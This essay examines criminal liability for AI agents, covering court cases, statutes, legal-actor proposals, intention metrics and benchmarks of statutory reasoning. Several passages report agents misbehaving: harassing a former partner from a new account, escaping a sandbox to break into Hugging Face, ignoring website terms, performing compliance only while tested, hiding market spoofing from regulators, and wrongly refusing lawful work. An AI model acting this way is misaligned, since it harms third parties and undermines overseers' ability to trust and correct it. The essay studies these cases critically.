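Two recent prosecutions concern people who built software that served strangers automatically. Roman Storm helped create Tornado Cash, which mixed users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Its core programs ran on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls, and from 2020 nobody could alter or stop them. Hackers used the service to launder stolen money.

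In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on whether he had conspired to launder money or evade sanctions. Prosecutors had emphasised what Storm and his partners still controlled, including the website through which many people used the service, and what they knew about the criminals among their users. After the verdict, Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

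Later that month, a senior Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, told an industry audience that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime" and that developers of neutral tools should generally not be responsible for others' misuse of them. His speech was about digital assets, but he described the law as "technology neutral". For AI agents, the important distinction may be between publishing a model and continuing to operate it, because a developer cannot recall a model it has released for anyone to download but can respond to what it learns about an agent running on its own servers.

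A Shanghai court went further in treating developers as the actors in the case of Alien Chat, an app that let users talk to AI companions. Some of the conversations were sexual. In September 2025, the court convicted two of the app's developers of producing obscene material for profit. One received four years in prison and the other eighteen months. An appeal court heard the case in January 2026.

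The Shanghai court held that the developers had produced the material, even though the users had chosen to have these conversations and the model had written the replies. It relied on standing instructions the developers had written to get around the underlying model's limits on sexual content. The Ninth Circuit, by contrast, attributed a purchase to the customer even though Perplexity's servers supplied the steps. The Shanghai court's reasoning is more persuasive where, as in that case, developers deliberately remove a restriction to get the kind of output they are on trial for. It would not justify convicting a developer whose safeguards simply failed.

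### Laws against blaming the AI

Under the consumer protection rule in Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, a business cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the unlawful statement or performed the unlawful act. If a shop's chatbot makes a false statement about a refund, the shop is responsible for it as if it had written the statement itself.

The other rule is part of Utah's criminal code. A person may be guilty of an offence if they commit it with the aid of generative AI, or if they "intentionally" prompt or otherwise cause the AI to commit it. This covers many of the cases that innocent agency does not, since that doctrine usually requires the intermediary to be a person. Under this rule, the nephew who orders an agent to rob his aunt could not argue that he had merely caused a machine to act.

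The rule's wording is slightly odd because it implies that software can "commit" an offence, although software cannot have the guilty mind that most offences require. A court can avoid this problem by reading the rule to mean that the AI performs the conduct and the human has the guilty mind. On that reading, the rule would not cover a company in OpenAI's position, because nobody there intentionally prompted the agents to enter Hugging Face, and a court would probably apply "intentionally" to other ways of causing the offence too.

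California's AB 316 stops defendants in civil cases from blaming an AI system's autonomy, but they can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. So neither state has made a company guilty of a crime merely because its AI agent performed the forbidden act.

### Should a company be guilty without fault?

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a proposal posted online after the attack, would close this gap. Whoever deploys an AI model would be liable, in criminal as well as civil law, as if they had done what it did. If an offence requires intention, courts would ask whether the AI had that intention, even if no human did. OpenAI would be guilty of hacking Hugging Face because its agents intended to do it.

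Unlike strict liability, this approach would still require intention. Like Hallevy's third model, it would require a state of mind in the software, but it would punish the company. The agents' transcripts might supply the evidence, although an AI model's written reasoning does not always explain what it did.

The main argument for the proposal is that the deployer is best placed to prevent harm and will invest more in safeguards if it can't escape liability by following a procedure. A reader added that if only careless or reckless companies are liable, a company may avoid looking for dangers, because whatever it finds could be used against it. Under a no-fault rule, ignorance doesn't protect the company, so it has more reason to investigate.

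Another reader objected by comparing the company to the owner of a dog that bites someone. The owner should pay the victim's medical bills and may have been negligent, but it would be "frankly deranged" to treat the owner as having bitten the victim. A criminal conviction publicly declares that the defendant did wrong, and under no-fault criminal liability a court would declare this even of a company that took every reasonable precaution. Civil liability can make companies pay for harm without convicting them of a crime.

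The proposal's defenders reply that an AI agent resembles an employee more than a dog, a comparison that supports them less than it seems to. One critic pointed out that if a human employee had carried out the same attack alone, prosecutors would have been very unlikely to charge OpenAI. But they could have charged the employee, who would also have lost access to the company's computers. With an AI agent, there is no individual for criminal law to punish as it normally would, and convicting the company is not an exact substitute. A court order restricting how the company tests or deploys the model may come closer.

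Another difficulty is that the proposal would also cover an individual who runs a downloaded model at home. That person can go to prison, whereas a company can only pay a fine or accept restrictions. Its author would treat individuals more leniently. A critic replied that hobbyists would otherwise set up companies just to shield themselves from prosecution.

American law already holds some executives liable without proof that they knew about an offence. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction and $250 fine of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem. An executive can avoid liability by showing that prevention was impossible. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026) asks whether AI executives would adopt stronger safeguards if they faced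 prosecution for what their systems do. *Park* supports a limited version of that idea, with small penalties and the same defence, but it is a poor model for long prison sentences.

Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud offers a better compromise. A large organisation is guilty if an employee or other associate commits fraud to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. A person must still commit the fraud, so the offence does not cover an AI agent acting alone. But a legislature could create a similar offence, with the same defence, for companies whose AI agents break into other people's computers. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the company intended the break-in, and the company could avoid conviction by showing that it had tested the sandbox properly, monitored its agents and acted on earlier escapes.

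## Could the law treat the agent itself as the actor?

A failure-to-prevent offence would still make the company the offender. O'Keefe and colleagues go further and propose imposing legal duties on the AI agent itself, which would make it a "legal actor". The law attributes a legal actor's acts to the actor itself and imposes duties on it, so a court can decide whether those acts broke those duties. A legal actor needs no rights, unlike a legal person such as a company, which has both rights and duties.

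Under this proposal, the agent that opened a second account to keep writing to the man's former partner would have broken its own duty not to harass her. A court could find that the agent broke this duty without first deciding what the man knew. He might also have broken a duty of his own.

### Duties without rights

The law already protects young children, people in comas and, in some countries, rivers, while imposing few or no duties on them. O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that rights and duties are separable, so a legislature could, conversely, impose duties on something that has no rights. The historical precedent they find is slavery, which they firmly reject as a model. They acknowledge that people may be strongly tempted to give AI agents rights as well once the agents become important to the economy.

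Their main argument is that an AI agent, unlike an ordinary tool, can read a statute, work out whether its next step would violate it, and choose a different step. After a stabbing, we blame the person and not the knife. But if a knife could perceive that somebody was about to commit murder with it, and could retract its own blade, they think it would be reasonable to require the knife to do so.

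One could object that the example only justifies requiring the knife's manufacturer to install the mechanism. O'Keefe and colleagues do want to impose such a duty on the people who build and direct agents. But they argue that if the agent has no duties of its own, people could give serious responsibilities to something with fewer legal duties than a human in the same job. They are especially concerned about government, where immunity often protects both officials and the state from lawsuits.

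Legislators have proposed setting a standard for the agent's behaviour without giving it any legal status. A California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered certain harms if a model caused them through conduct that would be a crime for a human. A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries on a similar basis. Both bills compare the software with a human but impose the duties on the developer. This achieves much of the purpose of treating the agent as a legal actor, at least where there is a developer to sue.

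### Where would the guilty mind come from?

Most offences require a mental state, and many people doubt that software has any. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the mental states that matter in law are often functional. An intention, for example, is largely a disposition to do what furthers a goal and avoid what frustrates it. An agent could have that disposition without feelings. They also think the law can take whichever approach best protects people, even if philosophers never settle whether an AI system has a mind. Courts already attribute states of mind to companies for practical reasons.

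Courts could infer an agent's state of mind from its instructions, its training and its written reasoning. They could presume that it knew whatever a user had typed into it. Researchers are also developing tools to interpret a model's internal workings, and these tools might one day show whether the agent foresaw a result. O'Keefe and colleagues would let judges and juries weigh all this evidence, but warn against treating the absence of guilty thoughts in an agent's written reasoning as proof of innocence.

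If none of this works, one proposal is to remove the mental element. The new offence would be called "deceptive business practice*", with an asterisk to distinguish it from the human version. An agent would commit it by making a false statement when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected harm. That would be a workable standard for testing agents, but unlike a normal criminal conviction, a finding that an agent had violated it would not establish that anyone was to blame.

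### A numerical test of intention

Computer scientists have tried to measure intention from behaviour alone. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, introduced a test that compares what an agent did with what it could have done. The test needs a mathematical model of the situation, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent and the probability of each outcome. From this model, a computer calculates three probabilities for the event in question:

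- *P*min is the lowest probability of the event that any course of action could have achieved.
- *P*max is the highest.
- *P* is the probability of the event given how this agent actually behaves.

Two numbers follow:

Agency = *P*max − *P*min

Intention quotient = (*P* − *P*min) ÷ (*P*max − *P*min)

Agency measures how much the agent could affect whether the event happens. The intention quotient measures how far the agent used that influence to cause the event, from 0 (it did everything possible to avoid the event) to 1 (it did everything possible to cause it).

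In the householder's case, suppose the event is that some device records the cleaner talking. An agent doing its best to prevent a recording would leave a 5% chance of one, because somebody else might switch on a microphone. An agent doing its best to cause one would raise the chance to 95%. The settings of the householder's agent produce an 86% chance. Its agency is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and its intention quotient is (0.86 − 0.05) ÷ 0.90 = 0.90.

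Now suppose the landlord has a separate system that usually records sound in the room. The agent can only vary the chance of a recording between 90% and 95%, and its settings produce 94.5%. The intention quotient is still 0.90, but agency is only 0.05. The agent's choices hardly mattered, so the quotient is weak evidence about its intention. For this reason, when the researchers average the quotient over several moments, they give more weight to moments when the agent had more influence.

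Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, applied the test to a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a crossing. A parked truck blocks the view and a puddle makes the road slippery. The test required agency of at least 0.5 for any finding. A quotient of 0.75 or more then counted as evidence of intention, and 0.25 or less as evidence against it.

In the original collision, the quotient was 0.73 but agency was only 0.18, so the test could not reach a finding. The program then examined variations of the same collision, for example with a less slippery road or without the truck blocking the view. The results for three different drivers were:

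| Simulated driver | Scenarios examined | Intention quotient | Agency | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intention |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | None |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence against intention |

These findings match how Cano Córdoba designed the drivers, which is encouraging, though the check was fairly easy to pass. The middle result may be the most useful to lawyers because it suggests that recklessness produces a score between the two thresholds.

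The test does not account for what the agent believed. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a car that misreads 30 km/h signs as 80, which may score as intending to speed although it is trying to obey the limit. That difference would matter in a criminal court. The test also does not reliably separate a goal from a side effect. If the householder's agent turned on every sensor it could find for security, it would score highly for intending to record the cleaner, even if her conversation played no part in its plan.

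There is a practical obstacle too. The simulated street had about 120,000 possible states, but nobody can list every state of the web or work out every way an agent might persuade a former partner to meet. Even a perfect score would be evidence only about the agent, not about what the householder wanted.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a method that doesn't require a complete model of the world. Evaluators would score a system from 0 to 4 on each of purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence, then average the scores. Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that a hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts would score about 3, but they haven't validated the method. They intend it to determine how much supervision a system needs. A high score would not show that the system intended a particular crime.

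### Using the agent's behaviour as evidence against people

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose examining an agent's behaviour to find the responsible humans. They treat its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for the standard of care. They then draw a graph linking the agent's actions to the choices of developers, deployers and users.

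In one example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and it creates further agents that copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user's request was harmless. A court using the graph would look at who made earlier decisions, such as letting the agent create others and setting what they could copy.

The proxy for care is the most convincing, because people choose an agent's safeguards. The proxy for foresight is much riskier in a criminal trial. Even if the householder's agent predicted that the microphone would pick up private conversations, that does not prove the householder foresaw it. The prediction might help to prove what the developer knew, but only if someone on the developer's staff had seen similar predictions during testing.

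Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, also want courts to ask when they should treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They separate this question from the agent's legal status, and argue that attributing intent in this way can serve the practical function of legal personhood without granting it.

### Risky agents without intentions

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that the search for a guilty mind in software is misguided. It holds that current AI agents do not have intentions as humans do and are not the responsible actors. If liability depended on an intention that software lacks, people could avoid liability by using software.

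They propose two solutions. The law could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. It could also hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to an objective standard, usually reasonable care. Under the second approach, a court would ask whether the company behind the man's agent had taken reasonable steps to stop it from harassing people, and would not need to determine the agent's intent.

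Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers people's mental states partly to protect their freedom. In *Counterman*, the Supreme Court worried that people unsure what the law allows would censor themselves. Software has no political liberty and does not censor itself out of fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection.

This argument would be stronger if the software were the defendant, but Ayres and Balkin would hold humans responsible, and people may well stop using an agent to speak if one careless instruction could lead to prosecution. Ayres and Balkin partly address this by keeping the ordinary defamation rules, with some adjustments, for a person who prompts a model and publishes the result. But both of their detailed examples, defamation and copyright, are mainly civil. If reasonable care were the standard for every offence, prosecutors could convict people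 for carelessness where the statute requires purpose. The approach is therefore better suited to compensation and regulation than to criminal convictions.

Ayres and Balkin agree with O'Keefe and colleagues more than their papers' titles suggest. Both would use objective standards, and both say people should not owe less care for using an AI agent instead of a human one. They disagree about whether the AI agent should have duties too.

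### Funds that courts can fine

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, argues that the legal side is the most feasible part of the proposal, because similar entities already exist. Spanish law recognises "entities without legal personhood", such as investment funds and communities of property owners. They have their own tax numbers and can hold separate assets, and authorities can fine them in their own name. Authorised unit trusts, a type of British investment fund, are similar.

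An AI agent could have a fund, perhaps built from its earnings, to pay fines and damages. A regulator would have to approve the agent before anyone deployed it, and could later withdraw its access to computing power.

Hernandez Delgado is more doubtful that developers can make agents obey the law reliably. An agent might learn to appear law-abiding during tests and behave differently afterwards, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". In that case, legal actor status could become a liability tool that rewards the appearance of obedience.

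Another weakness of the comparison with funds is that an investment fund breaks the law through the people who manage it. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), points out that nonhuman legal persons have worked through human officeholders for two thousand years. Her examples include companies, Hindu idols and rivers. The law can find, question, prosecute and replace these officeholders. The Spanish and British examples therefore show that a court can fine something that is not a legal person, but not that it can judge conduct no human carried out.

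### Laws that deny AI personhood

Some American states have ruled out personhood for AI. Mukherjee and Chang cite a 2022 Idaho statute, which says artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood", and a similar 2024 Utah statute. Federal courts have also refused to extend existing legal categories to AI. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), an appeals court held that only a human can be an inventor under patent law.

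Whether these statutes would stop a court from treating an agent as a legal actor depends on what "personhood" means. Mukherjee and Chang define it as the capacity to hold rights *or* bear duties. On that definition, imposing a duty on an agent makes it a person, which the statutes forbid. O'Keefe and colleagues define a legal person as having both rights and duties, so an agent with only duties would not be a person. Utah's laws are not entirely consistent, since its criminal code refers to generative AI "committing" an offence.

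A legislature would probably have to create a new legal status for AI agents before the law could treat one as the actor. Existing offences apply to persons, so a court that convicted software under them would be creating a new kind of defendant. The Ninth Circuit has already called Perplexity's shopping agent "a tool, not a person".

### What would convicting an agent achieve?

Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, focus on what they call Hard AI Crimes, in which a machine does what would be a crime for a human and no identifiable person is criminally to blame. They imagine a program that buys necessities for student rooms. It learns that other websites are cheaper than Amazon, starts to count more things as necessities, and buys ecstasy, which its developers could not reasonably have foreseen.

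They think punishing the program could have some benefits. If a court ordered its destruction, the owner would lose a valuable product, which would encourage other owners and developers to be more careful. A conviction would also be a public acknowledgment that the victims had been wronged. But it might lead people to see AI systems as responsible actors on a par with humans, and so strengthen demands for AI rights. The punishment would also harm innocent owners and users.

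Abbott and Sarch also consider attributing a human's guilty mind to the AI, as courts do with companies. This is difficult in the cases that interest them, because there may be no guilty human. They conclude that punishing AI is possible in theory but not justified. In their view, modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps with broader civil liability, would provide most of the benefits with less disruption.

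It is also unclear what a court would punish. Deleting one running copy of an agent would barely affect a company, because it can start another. Withdrawing the underlying model would affect every customer who uses it. If withdrawal is necessary to protect the public, a court or regulator could order it without convicting the software.

#### Deterrence without blame

Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, propose asking how to deter the agent rather than whom to blame. Their main example is a trading agent whose only goal is profit. It might discover spoofing, which means moving the price by placing orders it plans to cancel. When a human trader, Navinder Sarao, used software for spoofing around the time of the 2010 "flash crash", investigators could trace the scheme to him. If an AI trader devised the scheme by itself, there might be no person to trace it to.

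Nerantzi and Sartor think this agent could intend to manipulate the market but lacks the moral capacity that would make blame appropriate. They still think penalties could deter it, because it chooses whichever action has the highest expected value. They call such an agent a *machina economica*, after the perfectly rational human of economic theory. Critics of that theory object that real people are often irrational, and that it is wrong to use them as a means of deterring others. Neither objection applies to a machine that is designed to optimise and has no moral rights.

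Suppose spoofing would earn the agent $100,000, and it estimates a 10% chance that regulators will catch it. Spoofing then has a negative expected value only if the penalty exceeds $1 million. If the agent can halve the chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed $2 million. So the threat of punishment also gives the agent a reason to hide what it does.

The method works only if somebody has built the agent to count a penalty as a loss. An agent based on a language model may have no explicit formula for doing so, and a fine paid by its owner might not affect its choices. Deterring the agent then depends on how people design it. A research project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law reaches a similar conclusion. It compares AI agents to children, who may act intentionally without being culpable, and suggests punishing only the humans who fail to build in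 a compliance mechanism or who delegate carelessly.

### Would a guilty agent shield the humans?

Making agents capable of guilt would also change the criminal liability of the people around them. A nephew whose agent steals from his aunt might become only an accessory to the agent's theft. Prosecutors would then normally have to prove that he meant to help, which is easy if he gave an explicit order but much harder if he was merely reckless.

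For companies, by contrast, treating agents as employees who can be guilty could make conviction easier. It would remove one obstacle to convicting OpenAI for its agents' attack on Hugging Face, though prosecutors would still have to show that the attack was partly for the company's benefit.

O'Keefe and colleagues insist that they do not want to deflect responsibility from humans. In their view, calling the agent an actor makes it clearer that its developer and user are creating and directing one. That is a reasonable description, but the agent's status alone would not make the developer or user liable. A legislature would have to impose their duties separately.

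A separate fund for each agent could shield companies more directly. One of Hernandez Delgado's criteria for a suitable entity is that people connected with it are not automatically liable. If victims could claim only against the fund, a company could limit its losses by putting very little money into it. A similar problem arose in Roman law when slaves did business with a fund their master had given them. Mukherjee and Chang explain that the master was fully liable for transactions he had ordered, but otherwise only up to the value of the fund. Under a modern version of this rule, victims would be much better protected if a user had explicitly ordered the act than if the agent had acted on its own.

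A legislature could avoid both problems by providing that an agent's guilt never reduces anyone else's liability, and that whoever causes an agent to commit an offence is liable as if they had committed it personally. Utah's criminal code comes close to the second rule for people who act intentionally. Under both rules, prosecutors would rarely need to charge the agent, and its duties would serve mainly as a standard for the people who design and test it.

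## How can an agent recognise an offence from what it sees?

A duty to obey the criminal law is of little use to an AI agent that cannot tell, before it acts, whether its next step would be an offence. Checking the step against a list of forbidden verbs would not be enough, because statutes forbid only certain kinds of publishing, sending and recording, and people routinely use agents to do all three lawfully. Publishing a nude picture is usually lawful if the adult in it has agreed and may be a crime if he hasn't, but the agent uses the same upload tool either way. A request can also lead to an offence without containing a suspicious word, as when the householder only asked the agent to keep track of what happened at home.

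The other elements make the difference, and many of them are facts about people who have never dealt with the agent.

### What can the agent observe?

An agent knows its own action well, because it chooses the tool, the recipient and often the words. It can usually examine the content too. Age, consent, location and court orders are harder to establish. A photograph doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to its publication, but the agent may be able to find out from the user, that person or a written record. The agent can judge the user's intentions and beliefs only from the user's words and past behaviour.

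| Example | The agent can observe | The agent can ask about or look up | In the user's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages to a former partner | The wording, her request for no contact, the new account | Whether a court has ordered him to stay away | Whether he wants to frighten her or realises that he might |
| The album | The nudity, the public setting of the album | Who the man is, his age, whether he agreed | Whether she knows the picture is there and believes he agreed |
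| The microphone | That the microphone is on and picks up speech | Where the house is, who will be there, who agreed | Whether the householder wants sound |

Results are a separate problem because they haven't happened yet. If an offence requires that somebody suffers harm, the agent can only forecast it.

Asking the woman to approve the nude picture would settle whether she knows it is in the album, as a clear approval box did for the nephew. It would also give her a chance to stop. Until the agent has asked, a sensible test is whether the step would be an offence if she knew everything the agent has on record.

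Models often fail to notice that a fact is missing. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Yang and colleagues in which, 41.1% of the time, models silently assumed values for facts the user had left out and answered anyway. It also cites Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, gives credit for asking before the consequential step but not for a warning afterwards. The same rule suits criminal law, because a later warning cannot undo an upload.

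### A six-step check

An agent could work through the elements in this order, shown here for the living-room microphone:

1. **Name the act.** The agent describes what is about to happen in ordinary words. "Set audio to on" becomes "record everyone who speaks in the living room this week".
2. **Find the offences.** It looks for every offence whose conduct element the act could meet, including those with unfamiliar names. For fraud alone, Delage, Canu and colleagues (2026), in *Statutory AI*, list six articles of the French Penal Code.
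3. **List the missing facts.** Here these are the location of the house, who will be in the room and whether they have agreed. The agent looks them up or asks.
4. **Look for defences and exceptions.** One participant's advance consent is generally enough under US federal law but not in California.
5. **Estimate the chance that all the elements hold.**
6. **Compare the costs of error.** The agent may commit an offence, or it may decline something lawful.

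Most actions would not need the whole check. An agent that moves a dentist's appointment, for example, can stop after the second step. Keeping the steps separate also lets a developer see which one caused a mistake. *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026) treats two of these steps as separate tasks. A model has to match a description of a crime to any of 160 legal provisions and, separately, to any of 129 elements.

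### The album in numbers

Consider the moment before the agent publishes the former boyfriend's picture. All the figures that follow are invented.

Suppose that when users ask an agent to publish a nude picture of another adult, that adult has not agreed in 10% of cases. This is the base rate. The agent then notices that the picture reached the woman in a private message from a man who is now her former partner. Suppose such a history appears in 60% of the cases without consent but in only 5% of those with it. Bayes' rule combines these figures:

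P(no consent | history) = (0.60 × 0.10) ÷ (0.60 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.060 ÷ 0.105 ≈ 57%

In whole numbers, 100 of 1,000 requests lack consent, and 60 of those 100 have this history. Of the 900 requests with consent, 45 have this history. So 60 of the 105 requests with this history lack consent.

The offence also depends on her state of mind. Suppose that, if he has not agreed, there is an 80% chance that she both means to publish the picture and does not reasonably believe that he consents. If the other elements are clear, the chance of an offence is 0.57 × 0.80, or about 46%.

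To decide whether that is too high, suppose a wrongful refusal does 1 unit of harm and publishing a criminal image does 50. If *p* is the chance of an offence, the expected harm is 50*p* from acting and 1 − *p* from declining. These are equal when *p* is 1/51, or about 2%. Above that, declining has the lower expected harm. At 46%, the expected harm is about 23 from acting and about 0.5 from declining.

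The conclusion holds even if one of the assumptions changes substantially. If the base rate were 1% instead of 10%, the chance of an offence would be about 9%, still well above the threshold. If the criminal image were only five times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold would rise to 17%, still well below 46%. The agent should act only if both figures change. Asking the user may do less harm than either error, if the answer is reliable.

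The 46% figure leaves out cases in which he has not agreed but she honestly and reasonably thinks he has. She commits no offence in those cases, but he is just as exposed. A designer who wants to prevent harm, and not merely avoid convictions, should therefore use the 57% figure.

Base rates can also cause discrimination. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, warn that an agent might learn to treat men's requests as riskier than women's, and so refuse to do something for a man that it would do for a woman. A developer could avoid part of this problem by excluding the user's sex from the calculation, but other details may reveal it.

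An agent should weigh an offence by the harm to the person in the picture, not by the user's likely fine. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested twelve models and found that specifying a penalty can turn a legal duty into a calculation that favours breaking the law. Compliance rates differed by 46 percentage points between models under identical conditions, so a threshold that works with one model may not work with another.

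### How well do models apply statutes to facts?

Models can be excellent at applying a legal rule once somebody has settled the facts. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a task that an earlier study had set for 61 US federal judges. A driver injures a friend in an accident, and the court has to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies. Kansas would cap part of the damages at $250,000, while Nebraska would allow the full $750,000. The researchers varied the location of the accident, the state where the court sat and which friend seemed more sympathetic.

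GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors. But this was a civil case with only two possible answers, and the models received findings of fact, arguments from both sides and the full text of every authority cited. They did not have to find the relevant law or notice a missing fact, as an agent would.

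Finding the right offence has been harder, at least for older models. In *PROSLEX* (2026), models had to pick the sections of the Indian Penal Code that fit a case. OpenAI's GPT-4, reasoning step by step, scored 0.75 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly added sections. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about today's agents.

Exceptions to exceptions have also led AI models to make mistakes. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 questions right about an invented law on spacecraft certification. It then tried each of the other seven questions ten more times and got all 70 attempts wrong. A prompt that warned it about the problem reduced one kind of error from seven cases to four but introduced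 20 errors of the opposite kind.

By April most of these failures had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. The researchers work for a company that sells a competing system, so they have an interest in emphasising the instability. Still, anyone who relies on a model to recognise offences would need to repeat the tests after each update, including unannounced ones.

A list of elements can push a model towards finding guilt. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) tested a small open model on Chinese criminal cases, including some in which the defendant was known to be innocent. Without help, the model wrongly found guilt in 30% of the innocent cases. When it had to extract the offender, the victim, the act and the mental state, the figure rose to 56%. With a fuller check that also covered justifications such as self-defence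 and excuses such as insanity, it was 53%. Adding a second copy of the model to argue for the defence at each stage reduced the figure to 11%.

Along with that improvement, the share of guilty cases that the model missed rose from 4% to 34%. A defence lawyer's argument is therefore a useful part of the fourth step when the main danger is refusing lawful work. But if the possible offence is a threat to someone's life, a third would be far too many guilty cases to miss.

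*ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026), one of the newest tests, comes closer to an agent's real work. Agents had to copy the front pages of popular websites, most of which prohibit automated copying in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors. When the prompt linked to both documents, GPT-5.2 opened the terms on 83% of the sites that prohibited copying and robots.txt on all of them, but it complied with the prohibition on only 14%.

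The researchers examined 535 violations in which an agent gave a reason. In about 70%, the agent found nothing in robots.txt to stop it and disregarded the website's terms. In another 18.5%, it read the terms and wrongly concluded that they allowed copying. Breaking a website's terms is usually a breach of contract, not a crime, but an agent that stops at the first document that seems to give permission could make the same mistake with a criminal statute.

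Few legal tests measure whether a model recognises that it lacks the information to answer. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) observes that almost all legal tests include the correct answer among the options and count every error the same. *GRACE* (2026), which is based on Canadian federal statutes, is a partial exception, as 334 of its 1,915 examples are about reasoning under uncertainty.

### Predict the court or interpret the text?

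When the law is unclear, an agent could predict what a court would decide or interpret the statute itself. O'Keefe and colleagues' workshop discussed the first approach, which researchers call judgment prediction. It ties the agent to an institution with authority to settle the question, and it produces the probability used in the fifth step. But many legal questions never reach a court. Supporters of law-following AI also point out that the agent must not count its chances of bribing a judge or hiding evidence, even if counting them would make the prediction more accurate.

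Predicting judges' decisions accurately may also mean copying their faults. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave an older model, GPT-4o, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The issue was whether a person who aids and abets a crime must have directed the help specifically at that crime. When precedent supported the conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, whereas about 40% of the judges did. The researchers could not prompt the model to imitate the judges. If they had succeeded, an agent using that model might have been more willing to help a likeable user do something illegal.

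In the car accident study, GPT-5's legally correct answers would have matched only 52% of the judges' rulings. Posner and Saran acknowledge that some judges may have been using discretion the law gave them, so not every departure was necessarily a mistake.

The agent also needs a method for interpreting the text. Hernandez Delgado warns that an agent that follows only the letter of the law may find the closest alternative that the wording does not forbid. For example, if a rule forbids recording, the agent could stream the sound live to the householder and save nothing. An agent that follows the law's purpose would not do this, but it would have to make the kind of contestable value judgments that following the law was supposed to avoid. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) recommends testing whether models use accepted methods of legal interpretation, which would at least narrow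 the choice of method.

An agent about to act does better to start with the statute's text and the decided cases, and to use prediction where they leave real doubt. A person who disagrees can then challenge the agent's reasons, which a bare prediction of "46%" does not provide.

### Conflicting and neglected laws

Suppose a user in a state that requires only one participant's consent asks an agent to record a video call with a friend in California. The model in the car accident study knew which court was hearing the case, but here no court is involved yet, and prosecutors in either state might claim that their law applies. The agent could follow the stricter rule and ask the friend for consent. That approach works when one law forbids what another permits, but not when one law requires what another forbids. It could also let a country with only a slight connection to the task restrict what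 everyone else may do. Tests are of limited help because a high score on one jurisdiction's law may not carry over to another's.

Rarely enforced laws raise a different problem. Some American states still have statutes against adultery, and an agent that took them literally might refuse to book a hotel room. O'Keefe and colleagues compare automatic compliance to perfect enforcement, which people often resent even for laws they support, such as traffic rules. It could also give neglected laws effects that legislators never intended. An agent that predicts court decisions must also distinguish the chance that a judge would find an offence from the chance that anyone would bring the case. If it uses the second, it will help with any crime that the police tend to ignore, including some serious ones. Somebody has to decide which laws an agent may treat as obsolete, and neither predicting judgments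 nor interpreting statutes determines who that should be.

Models may at least apply vague standards, such as what a reasonable person would do, much as jurors do. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a study in which models and jurors both gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness. Most legal scholars think cost and effectiveness should matter more, so a model's agreement with jurors does not show that its answer is right.

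### Split tasks and false claims of consent

A user can also divide an offence into steps that each look lawful. Suppose he asks an agent to find out where a woman works, check when her gym closes, buy a prepaid phone and hire a car for Friday evening. Suppose also that one user in 1,000 is planning to stalk someone, and that each of these errands is three times as common among stalkers as among other users. A single errand raises the chance that he is planning to stalk her from 0.1% to 0.3%. If the errands are otherwise unrelated, all four together raise it to about 7.5%. An agent using the 2% threshold from the album example would carry out all four errands if it examined each alone, but would stop if it considered them together.

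The agent therefore needs to remember earlier requests and examine the whole plan. That does not help if the user gives each errand to a different company's agent. The companies could share their records, but this would mean monitoring many innocent people to catch a few guilty ones.

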